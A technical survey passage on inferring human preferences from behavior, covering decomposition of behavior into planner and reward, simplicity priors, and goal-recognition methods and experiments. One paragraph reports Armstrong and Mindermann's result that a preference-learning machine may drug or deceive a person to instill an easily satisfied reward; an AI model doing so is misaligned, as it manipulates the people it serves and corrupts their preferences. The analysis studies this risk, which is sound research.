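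Opposite rewards can also fit the same behavior when neither planner is perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, the two possible rewards are exact negatives of each other, and Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs in either case.

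If we could read the algorithm in Alice's head, we might be able to tell which story is true by checking whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would need to know what each variable in the algorithm refers to, and the variables in a brain aren't labeled.

### The conjecture about the intended pair

The results so far are proven, given a reasonable language, but they don't show that the intended pair is any longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a pair agreeing with human judgments about rationality is not close to the minimum length. Their argument for this, which they say is mostly qualitative, has three parts.

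Human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The intended planner has to reproduce such effects exactly, including the way anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one in every state. That calculation is trivial under the degenerate pairs, because the demonstrator either never makes a mistake or makes the worst possible one at every step.

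They also argue that judgments about rationality depend on who makes them. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about what is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say about their own values. So when someone separates a demonstrator's wants from mistakes, the result contains information about that person's own culture and history, which the demonstrator's policy need not contain.

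Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behavior for a very long time, without success.

The referee called the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, but found the authors' explanation convincing after reading their response.

### If the intended pair is the shortest

A critic can accept all the theorems and still expect simplicity to select the intended pair. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so a short description of the pair requires a short description of the policy. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is a billion bits long and works by running a model of their planner on their reward. Then the shortest degenerate pair is that program plus a wrapper that turns the policy into a copying reward or an indifferent planner. The intended pair doesn't need the wrapper, so it is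 slightly simpler, and the proofs don't rule this out.

On this view, only the difference in description length between the intended pair and the policy matters. The intended pair is complicated, but so is the behavior of a human brain in a varied world. It also doesn't matter that the pair settles questions the policy leaves open. The phrase "the first thousand prime numbers" is far shorter than the list itself, even though it also determines what would come next, which the bare list doesn't. In the same way, a planner and a reward can determine which actions are mistakes and still be the shortest description of the policy.

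A standard identity in the theory of description length shows what the two sides disagree about. Let π* be the shortest program for the policy. Up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where the last term is the number of extra bits needed to extract the pair from that program. If the program already consists of a planner and a reward, a few bits are enough to mark where one ends and the other begins. If it is organized in some other way, the extra bits have to specify which of the person's tendencies are biases and which are wants. They would have to say, for instance, that paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, while paying more because it tastes better is not.

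The critic is right that complexity alone proves nothing. The long history of failure is also weak evidence, because a method for extracting the pair could be short to state and still impossible to use. For example, "Try every program in order of length until one outputs this policy, then cut it at a certain point" is a short instruction, but no philosopher or economist could have carried it out.

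The variety of human judgments is better evidence for the conjecture. Suppose a million ways of separating a person's wants from their mistakes would each seem reasonable to somebody. At most a constant times 2ᵏ pairs lie within k bits of the minimum, so most of the million must lie about 20 bits or more above it, up to an additive constant. If the intended pair is unrelated to the shortest one, the chance that they coincide is about one in a million.

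The critic's best answer is that there might be a natural separation between reward and planner. Every other separation would then take longer to describe because it modifies the natural one, just as an arbitrary exception lengthens a law of physics. That would require the brain to contain something like a reward and something like a planner that serves it. It seems more likely that the shortest account of human behavior has many interacting parts, and that people would still have to debate which parts a machine should respect and which it should improve on. In that case, choosing the simplest account might give the right description of the brain without showing what the person wants.

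### The comparison with physics

The critic's second argument is that the same reasoning would discredit simplicity in physics, where most people trust it to find the real laws. Let L be the laws of nature, C the initial conditions and E = L(C) everything that ever happens. E also follows from no initial conditions and a law that E happens, or from initial conditions E and a law that does nothing. Both pairs can use the shortest program for E, so each is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that produces E.

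*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post defending the paper, explains why choosing between theories that fit the same data matters for preferences but not for physics. If a theory said that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, no data could distinguish it from general relativity, but engineers would get the same results with either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behavior, but a machine maximizing one would act very differently from a machine maximizing the other. A commenter on the post gives two examples of such accounts. One treats a person's coffee drinking as a habit they would rather not have. Another treats their refusal to try heroin as a mistake, since they would show every sign of wanting it afterwards. With a suitable planner, each account can fit all their behavior.

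This answer is incomplete, because scientists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. The law that E happens implies that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. For such counterfactual questions, the critic is right that the proofs apply to physics as much as to preferences.

The remaining difference is in the evidence. A physicist can drop a stone from many heights and see the starting conditions each time, so a law that ignored them would soon fail. To test a model of a person in the same way, an observer would have to see the same planner applied to many different known rewards, but ordinary behavior never shows the observer the reward.

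### What a gap of a few bits can decide

Suppose the critic is right and the intended pair's description is 20 bits shorter than that of each degenerate pair. Twenty bits is a tiny fraction of a billion bits, but a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the intended pair about a million times as probable as any one of them. A gap of constant size can therefore be decisive once someone has fixed the description language.

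The choice of language can change the gap, though. Switching languages adds or removes a constant number of bits, which can easily exceed 20. When people use simplicity to predict events, a poor choice of language matters less as observations accumulate, because theories that mispredict lose probability. Here all the pairs predict the same behavior, so observations cannot correct for a poor choice.

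The opposite reward shows how delicate this can be. If (p, R) and (−p, −R) are equally long, they are equally probable, and the average of R and −R is zero. If the original pair is one bit shorter, its probability is twice as high, and the average is

(2/3)R − (1/3)R = R/3,

which ranks all policies exactly as R does. A machine that maximizes the average would then serve the person well, at least if only these two pairs were in play. If the negated pair is one bit shorter, the average is −R/3 and the machine does the reverse. Everything depends on whether "maximize" or "minimize" happens to be the shorter instruction.

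If the conjecture is true, however, the intended pair may be thousands of bits longer than the degenerate ones. No reasonable description language would close that gap, so the case against simplicity would be robust. Even if the critic is right, the case for simplicity would rest on a small margin that a different language could erase.

An observer could also exclude the degenerate pairs by assuming that people want something and do better than chance at getting it. This assumption takes very few bits to state, and it removes the zero reward and the anti-greedy planner. But other bad pairs can take their place, such as one that copies the person's behavior in most states and gives them a real goal in the rest. If the intended pair has a long description, the observer may have to keep adding exclusions until they have described the intended pair by hand.

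### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that no amount of observation could supply. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because the theorems apply to human observers too, yet people often agree about what others want.

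The post *Normative assumptions* describes such an assumption as an extra update, using expressions of regret as an example. Suppose someone buys a coffee and then says they wish they hadn't. One pair of planner and reward function describes a person who regrets a lapse. Another describes a perfectly rational person who wanted both the coffee and to say that sentence. Both pairs fit the behavior, so if their odds start at one to one, ordinary updating leaves them there. An observer who assumes that expressions of regret usually reflect real mistakes might multiply the odds for the first pair by ten, giving it a probability of 10/11. Multiplying its prior odds by ten would have the same effect, though one calculation may be much easier than the other.

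The number of assumptions needed is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples, such as "anchoring, as shown here, is a bias", are enough to give an algorithm a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then learn the rest from novels, psychology papers and other writing about what people want. Without that rough idea, the algorithm can only treat the same texts as more behavior to predict.

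In the pessimistic scenario, wants and biases don't form separate groups, so a few labeled examples don't generalize. Armstrong has argued that anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste, since an irrelevant number and a better flavor both change what someone will pay for chocolate. Anchoring may even resemble a taste more than it resembles hindsight bias or racial bias. An algorithm would then go wrong as soon as it moved beyond the labeled cases, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help. One commenter suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, because some biases affect the two differently, but someone still has to say which differences count as bias.

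These assumptions matter even more if the machine can influence the person. A complete policy includes what someone would do after a machine had drugged or deceived them. One pair that fits treats the drugged person as rational, with new wants. Another keeps the original reward and treats the planner as broken. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may drug the person even if it gives the first interpretation only a small probability ε. It can choose which new reward Rᵃ to instill, and its expected return is then

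ε · (best value under Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) · (value under R of pursuing Rᵃ).

If Rᵃ is very easy to satisfy and pursuing it sacrifices little reward under R, this can exceed what the machine would get by leaving the person alone.

### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether weak assumptions would be enough in practice. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. This can't be sufficient on its own, because always minimizing the negated reward is also a consistent way to plan. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

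Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators in random 14×14 grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Two overvalued immediate rewards, and only one of them foresaw its own temptations. Another looked only a few steps ahead, and the last two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each also had a noisy version that sometimes took worse actions. A neural network served as the planner. When some rewards were known, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

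The table below gives the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by planning with the inferred reward. Values are percentages of the maximum, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
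| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes noisy planning | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Fixed planner, calculated exactly | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues thought this benefit was small compared with the loss from using a network. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation recovered 98.1%, while the learned planners recovered only about 87%. Their judgment holds for demonstrators without noise, but the exact calculation failed badly for the noisy ones, so the case for learning the planner is stronger than they suggest.

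The row with no near-optimal start comes close to demonstrating the theorems directly. Nothing in that method favored a sensible planner over a strange one, and the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it predicted behavior best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the method that started near optimal and only 25.7% for the exact calculation, which found the best rewards for that demonstrator. (Ties between equally good actions lower all these scores.) So when the planner is unknown, a method can predict behavior correctly after a change in the environment without having found the intended reward.

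Later work has strengthened the assumptions in different directions. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take the reward as given and estimate a driver's biases from simulated trips, using a detailed psychological model in which the driver attends to only some of the objects on the road. With 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 trips each, they could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times as large, so a driver who plans at all tends to notice parked cars whatever the bias, and the more serious bias therefore has less effect on behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is fixed, and infers rewards from someone who is still learning the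 task.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) rely entirely on known rewards. They train a network to map behavior directly to rewards, without modeling a planner. For every type of demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' grids, the network recovered nearly all the available reward and matched or beat the earlier method that used known rewards.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm with demonstrators who, like someone holding the map upside down, circled the mirror image of the goal. On a scale where 1 means at the goal and 0 means no closer than at the start, a policy trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods scored below 0. The score for the inferred reward fell to 0.50 with 80 training tasks instead of 1,280 and 100 labeled states per task instead of 10,000.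 When the labeled states didn't cover everything the arm might do, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the arm could exploit without completing the task.

The method requires demonstrators who behave like those in the training data and the true reward for each training task. In a simulator, the experimenters set those rewards. For real people, someone would have to say what the person wanted in each task, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to obtain such labels.

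## Goal-state priors in inverse planning and plan recognition

Learning how a demonstrator plans takes many examples with known rewards. Researchers who study goal recognition usually avoid this by assuming a planner, and they also assume that the demonstrator wants to reach one of a few listed states. The observer gives each listed goal a prior probability and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal).

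Psychologists call this inverse planning, and computer scientists call a close relative plan recognition or goal recognition. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), comes from the assumed planner, which is usually noisily rational. In a typical version, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the fewest steps in which it can reach the goal if it starts with that action. The agent moves at random when β = 0 and rarely makes mistakes when β is large.

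Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the five-state corridor, and the list contains only the two ends, with equal priors and β = 1. If the goal is the east end, going right first takes 2 steps in total and going left first takes 4, so the agent goes right with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.88. If the goal is the west end, it goes right with probability 0.12. After one step right, the observer gives the east end a probability of 0.88, and after two steps 0.98.

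These assumptions remove most of the ambiguity found in other methods. Because every step has a reward of −1, no candidate is a rescaled version of another, and someone who cares twice as much about arriving looks like someone with a higher β. Potential shaping can't turn one destination into another, because different destinations require different moves in at least one state. The list of candidates contains no rewards for copying behavior, and the assumption that the planner tends to move toward its goal rules out the opposite reward.

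The method can find the intended reward only if someone has put it on the list of candidate goals. If it is there and the planner is accurate, observing enough trips from different starting points will identify it. If it is missing, the method still divides all the probability among the listed goals, and more data shift that probability toward whichever one makes the behavior most probable.

### Four models of what an agent might want

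Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way, and which kinds of goals they consider. Participants watched a dot, described in the instructions as an alien, move around a maze. In the first two experiments, the maze had three marked destinations, A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap.

Baker and colleagues compared people's judgments with four models. In the single-goal model, the agent heads for one destination until it arrives, and any detour is a mistake. In the changing-goal model, the agent may switch to another goal after any step, with a fixed probability. In the subgoal model, the agent may want to pass through one other square on the way. The fourth model, a simple alternative to inverse planning, uses only the latest move and treats whatever the agent just moved toward as its goal.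 It is mathematically equivalent to the changing-goal model with a switching probability of 1.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched part of an alien's path and rated how likely each destination was. In the second, another 16 watched a longer path and rated how likely each destination was to have been the alien's goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete trips to a single marked goal, then predicted which of two paths the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the average judgments, cross-validated so that models with more parameters gain no unfair advantage.

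| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The single-goal model came last in every experiment. One path in the first experiment, where the agent went around the end of a wall instead of through a gap in it, shows why. Destination B lay beyond the gap, so an agent heading there would have gone through, and people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the agent then turned clearly toward B, people changed their minds at once. The single-goal model still gave A the higher probability, because under a single goal all the earlier steps counted against B. The latest-move model matched people's judgments after the turn but not one step earlier. The move just before the turn was equally consistent with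 A and B, so this model rated them about equal, without using the evidence from the detour.

The single-goal model also had to assume a much noisier agent to match people's judgments in that experiment (β = 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model). When a model's list of goals is too narrow, behavior that those goals don't explain can be attributed to noise, so an observer might conclude that someone is clumsy when they actually changed their mind.

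In the third experiment, the single-goal model always predicted the most direct route, even after the alien had detoured through the same square on several trips. The changing-goal model attributed the detours to changes of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes in the future. Only the subgoal model predicted that the alien would pass through that square again when it started somewhere new.

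### How much a subgoal has to explain

Baker and colleagues note that complicated goals can always fit behavior better than simple ones. For example, one could add subgoals to account for every bend in a path. They also note that Bayes' rule limits this by giving each complicated goal a lower prior.

Suppose the prior gives a probability of one half to "no subgoal" and divides the other half equally among the 136 squares of a 17×8 grid, the size used in the third experiment. Suppose also that a step away from the goal is e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable than a step toward it, and that a subgoal at the right square would turn every wrong step into a correct one. The odds in favor of that subgoal after k wrong steps are then

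e²ᵏ / 136.

After two wrong steps, the odds in favor of a subgoal are 0.4, so an occasional mistake is the better explanation. After three, they are about 3. If the agent makes two wrong steps on each of two trips, and both trips pass through the same square, the odds are about 22. People's predictions similarly showed that they inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was large or when several trips passed through the same square.

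More data can overcome this preference for simple goals, but not a rule that allows only single destinations. Baker and colleagues also suggest that observers learn which kind of goal to expect. For each experiment, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths. The changing-goal model made the paths most probable in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. In each case, the same model also best predicted people's judgments.

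The correlations measure the models' agreement with people's judgments, not their success at finding an agent's goal. The experimenters drew the paths and told participants that the aliens were intelligent and moved toward goals. In the first two experiments, they also marked the possible destinations. The results are good evidence that people reason roughly as the richer models do when they have a suitable list of possible goals, but the experiments didn't test what happens when the agent's actual goal is missing from that list.

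### Recognizing a plan from its cost

Computing the probability of every action in every state is impractical in large environments. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to use ordinary planning software, which takes a goal and returns a cheap sequence of actions that achieves it. Let O be the observed actions, which may be only some of those the agent took. For each candidate goal G, the method runs the planner twice, once requiring a plan that includes O in the right order and once requiring a plan that doesn't. The difference in cost is

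Δ = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O).

Ramírez and Geffner assume that the odds of seeing O, if the goal is G, are exp(−βΔ) to 1. This gives the likelihood

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Suppose β = 1 and there are two candidates. The observed actions save 2 steps on the way to goal A, so Δ = −2 and the likelihood is 0.88. They add 2 steps on the way to goal B, so Δ = 2 and the likelihood is 0.12. With equal priors, the probability of A is

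0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

If the observer had given A a prior of only 0.1, it would be

(0.1 × 0.881) / (0.1 × 0.881 + 0.9 × 0.119) ≈ 0.45.

Given the same actions, B is now slightly more probable. Unless the observer has a good reason for the priors, such as how often people go to each place, a conclusion based on a few actions may depend more on the priors than on the behavior.

The likelihood also favors goals that leave the agent little choice of route. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes one step forward, and its three possible goals are straight ahead, ahead to the left, and ahead to the right. The step is on a shortest path to all three. But avoiding it would add 2 steps to the route to the goal straight ahead and none to the routes to the others, so the likelihoods are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.5. With equal priors, the goal straight ahead gets a probability of 0.47 and each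 of the others gets 0.27. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable, since the goal straight ahead predicts the step better.

Because the formula compares only the best plan of each kind, it can overstate how well the observed actions fit a goal that can be reached in several ways. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observed actions, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5, but an agent choosing among the four at random would take those actions a quarter of the time.

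Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, with equal priors and 15 problems for each amount of data. They generated plans for a hidden goal and gave the method a sample of the actions. The table shows how often the hidden goal was among the most likely ones, and how many goals on average tied for first place. An optimal planner calculated the costs in every column except the last.

| Domain | Goals on the list | Hidden goal found, 10% of actions | Goals tied for first | Hidden goal found, 50% of actions | Goals tied for first | Found by a fast, approximate planner, 50% of actions |
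|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 100% | 6 | 100% | 2.2 | 54% |
| Carrying keys in a grid | 7.5 | 75% | 1.4 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 15 | 100% | 1.8 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 90% | 2.3 | 100% | 1.2 | 100% |
| Student activities on a campus | 2 | 93% | 1.3 | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Preparing meals | 3 | 88% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.3 | 100% |

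When given half the actions, the optimal planner never missed the hidden goal. Some of the early scores overstate the method's accuracy, because it can get credit when the hidden goal ties with five others. The results show that differences in plan cost are enough to pick the right goal from a list of candidates, but the list always included the hidden goal.

### Agents whose plans fail

People sometimes act before they have thought far enough ahead, so a planner that always finds a good route is a poor model of them. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models an agent that searches through a limited number of possible future states, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again. The paper's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of guesses about the agent's goal and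 current plan. After each new action, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it.

In one test, an agent in a maze wanted a blue gem behind two locked doors. Each key opened only one door. The agent should have collected two more keys first, but it used its only key on the first door and got stuck. SIPS correctly identified the blue gem as the goal, because an agent that wants that gem but plans only a few steps ahead is likely to make that mistake.

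Two other methods failed to identify the agent's goal. One, based on Ramírez and Geffner's approach, assumes that the agent can still reach every goal. Once the key was gone, it gave all three gems equal probability, even though it had earlier ruled out the red one. In another failed trip, its inference converged on the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach.

Bayesian IRL, which here assumed that the agent knew the best route but sometimes took a wrong step, inferred that the goal was the red gem, partly because of its discount factor. Discounting makes a distant reward worth little, so the method predicts that an agent with a distant goal will act almost at random. Purposeful moves therefore count as evidence for nearby goals, and the discount factor in effect adds an unintended prior favoring them.

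Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the methods with the judgments of eight people on ten trips, six of which included a detour or a failure. The correlation with the average judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL, even though that version of Bayesian IRL had been given the test trips in advance.

The advantage of SIPS is clearest for failed plans. Three-quarters of the way through ordinary trips in four domains, it ranked the true goal first 67% to 91% of the time, compared with 80% to 100% for the version of Bayesian IRL that had seen the trips in advance. When agents took optimal routes, the method based on plan costs ranked the true goal first every time by that point, but it took up to 30 times as long as SIPS. On trips by five real people, SIPS scored 79% in the maze and 73% in a task about spelling words with blocks.

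All these tests used lists of 3 to 20 goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a limitation because people can have infinitely many goals.

### Longer lists and goals proposed along the way

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) addressed that limitation in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They asked people to guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks, without giving them a list of options. There were 145 to 807 possible English words, depending on the blocks. Considering every word at every step would be slow, so their algorithm proposes a few words that complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the moves.

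Suppose someone is stacking letters to spell a word and puts "i" on top of "nk". "Pink" is a natural guess. If they then put "t" on top of "p", the letters still suggest "pink", but someone spelling that word would have no reason to cover the "p". Inverse planning therefore lowers the probability that "pink" is the goal.

They compared the algorithm's guesses with those of 100 people in 16 scenarios, scoring the overlap between the two sets of probabilities from 0 to 1. The algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for guessing from letters alone. Different groups of people overlapped by only 0.44, so the algorithm came fairly close, but the differences between the methods were small. When the first few moves suggested a wrong word, such as "atom" or "custom", people held on to it for too long, and so did the algorithm when it used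 two guesses at a time.

On average, the algorithm assigned the true word a probability of only about 0.15 to 0.18. That is far better than choosing at random from hundreds of words, but much less certain than with short lists. The average also includes the early steps, when there is little evidence, which lowers the figure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had to change the prior, because the model matched people poorly when it used the raw frequencies of words in ordinary text. It did better when they made the frequencies more equal, since people playing a word game expect rarer words than they would in conversation. A prior based on how often goals occur in one setting can therefore be wrong in another.

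Language models can also supply candidate goals and priors. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model suggest what an agent might prefer, then uses inverse planning to weigh the suggestions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the list of goals with short programs.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system for a robot that helps someone cook. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done. As the person acts, the model drops dishes that their actions no longer support and adds others. In cooking tasks, most of them simulated, BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only language or only actions.

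BALI can also ask a question when its uncertainty, measured as entropy, exceeds C · log n, where n is the number of proposed dishes and C is the current penalty for interrupting. With two equally likely dishes, the robot asks whenever C is below 1. If one of the two has a probability of 0.95, it asks only when C is below about 0.29. However, the entropy covers only the dishes the language model proposed. If the intended dish isn't among them and another seems almost certain, the robot is unlikely to ask.

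Language models can also choose the goal from a fixed list. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a domain, the candidate goals and some of an agent's actions, and compared them with a method that counts how many of the actions required for each goal have already appeared. That method's top choices included the true goal in 45% of problems with 10% of the actions and in 99% with all of them. The corresponding figures for the open model GPT-OSS-20B were 67% and 97%, though it named nearly five goals on average when given 10% of the actions. For GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's strongest model, they were 47% and 79%.

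GPT-4o, an older model, started at 44% and reached only 45% when given every action. Gusmão and colleagues explain such results by saying that some models stay anchored to their prior knowledge of a domain. In the hardest domain, though, prior knowledge seems to have helped little. Given every action, GPT-4o named an average of 1.9 out of 7.3 goals and was right 25% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

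### Motives that a list of destinations leaves out

The single-goal prior failed in the mazes because agents changed goals or had subgoals. Other motives don't fit a list of destinations at all.

The first case is a preference about the route. Someone could reach the office in 10 minutes by the main street but takes a 14-minute path along the river because it is pleasant. When the observer sees them on the river path, Δ for the office is 4, which gives the office a likelihood of about 0.02. A café equally close by either route has a likelihood of 0.5. With equal priors and β = 1, the observer is 97% sure that the walker is going to the café. The method will infer the right destination as the walker gets closer to the office, but a machine that has learned only the destination will send them down the main street. A subgoal on the river would handle this case if the walker always wants to pass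 the same spot.

A person may also be trying to avoid something. Someone who moves away from a barking dog and stops at a bench looks as if they wanted to reach the bench. If the dog later lies down beside the bench, an observer who inferred that goal will predict that the person goes there again. Ramírez and Geffner's planners allow goals with a negative condition, such as "not near the dog". But that condition applies only when the plan ends, so it can't express a wish to keep away from the dog the whole time.

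Some activities have no end state. Suppose a guard starts in the middle of the corridor and patrols from state 3 to 4, back through 3 to 2, and so on. The candidate goals are the two ends, and β = 1. After successive steps, the single-goal observer gives the east end a probability of 0.88, 0.5, 0.12 and 0.5, and the cycle repeats for as long as the patrol lasts. A model that allows the goal to change would fit better, but it would describe a guard doing a single job as someone who keeps changing their mind.

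Trade-offs cause a less obvious error. Someone prefers café A to café B but won't walk more than three extra minutes for it. A was close enough on 70% of past trips, so they went there on those trips. An observer who treats each trip as having one goal might learn a prior of 0.7 for A. If the person moves to a house from which A is always ten minutes farther than B, they will always go to B, but the observer will still expect A on 70% of trips. The observer has learned which goals the person pursued, but not how much each was worth to them. Baker and colleagues sketch a broader model in which goals depend on general preferences, but they didn't test it in these experiments.

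Finally, the agent may have no goal. Someone in the middle of the corridor who tosses a coin to decide each step will go right twice in a row a quarter of the time. The observer from the first example will then be 98% sure that they want to reach the east end. The participants in the maze experiments had been told that the aliens had goals, so neither they nor the models had to allow for this possibility. Baker and colleagues suggest including explanations in which a thing moves without any intention. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices is based on the same idea.

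### When no listed goal fits

Most of these methods cannot report that the right goal is missing. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 version could, in a sense, because it accepted a goal only if the observed actions belonged to an optimal plan for it, so it could reject every goal on the list. But it could also reject every goal when the agent was heading for a listed one by a slightly inefficient path, which is why they replaced it. *domain independent goal recognition* adds that their approach never reconsiders a goal once it has eliminated it.

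| Method | What happens when no listed goal fits |
|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, single goal | It treats the misfit as noise and favors the closest goal |
| Baker and colleagues, changing goal | It explains the behavior as a series of changes of mind |
| Baker and colleagues, subgoal | It may add a stop at any square, but then continues to a final goal |
| Ramírez and Geffner, 2009 version | It rejects every goal |
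| Ramírez and Geffner, 2010 version | It ranks the listed goals, and their probabilities add up to 1 |
| SIPS, 2020 | It favors the listed goal that best fits a short-sighted plan |
| Word-guessing algorithm, 2024 | It proposes more words, but only from its dictionary |
| Language models tested by Gusmão and colleagues | The prompt requires scores for the listed goals that add up to 1 |
| BALI | It proposes new goals and may ask a question |

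Recent work on goal recognition mostly keeps the fixed list of possible goals. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines the task with a given set of them. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) allows each candidate to be a network of tasks, which could describe a patrol better than a destination does, but the set of candidates is still finite.

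A simple remedy is to add "none of these" to the list, with a prior of 0.1, and to assume that under this option the agent tosses a coin at every step. After 20 steps, the patrolling guard's path is about 5,900 times as likely under coin tossing as under a goal at either end of the corridor, so "none of these" has a probability of 99.8%. The observer then knows that the list is inadequate, but still doesn't know what the guard is doing.

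The remedy fails when someone moves efficiently toward a goal that isn't on the list. Suppose a person walks from state 2 to a lamp in state 4, and the list contains only the two ends and "none of these". Someone heading for the east end would take the same two steps, so the observer gives the east end a probability of 92% and lowers "none of these" from 10% to about 7%. The observer can discover the mistake if the person stops at the lamp, but by then a machine that tries to help early may already have carried their things to the wrong place.

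Robots that learn from physical corrections face the same problem. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because they want it to keep its distance, although none of the objectives on the robot's list involves distance from people. Standard methods treat the push as evidence about which listed objective is right, so the robot learns something the person didn't mean. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the uncertainty covers only the listed objectives.

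In the 2018 paper's solution, the robot learns less from a correction that would be an inefficient way to pursue every objective it considers. This should help with the push, which would look pointless under all of them, but not with the person walking to the lamp, whose steps fit a listed goal perfectly.

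## Short programs and formulas as goals

No list of destinations can hold every goal people have, but a small language can generate an unlimited number of goals. Take three rooms, A, B and C, and the goal "visit A, then B, and never C". A reward that depends only on the current room can't express this goal, because B is worth reaching only after A. A table could give a reward to each sequence of rooms. With six moves, 57 of the 3⁶ = 729 sequences satisfy the goal. With twelve moves, 4,083 of the 531,441 sequences do. The number of nonzero rewards grows with the number of moves, but the sentence describing the goal stays the same length.

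The table shrinks again if the state records whether the agent has been to A and C. But then the observer has to know in advance what the agent must remember to do the task. A prior over expressions lets the observer infer that too.

### How a grammar assigns probabilities

A grammar is a set of rules for building expressions, and a probabilistic grammar gives each choice a probability. Suppose a goal is either one of three rooms (A, B or C) or two smaller goals joined by "and", "or" or "then", and each of these six options has a probability of 1/6. "A then C" takes three choices, so its probability is 1/6³ = 1/216. "(A or B) then C" takes five, so its probability is 1/7,776. Each extra symbol divides the probability by six, or about 2.6 bits.

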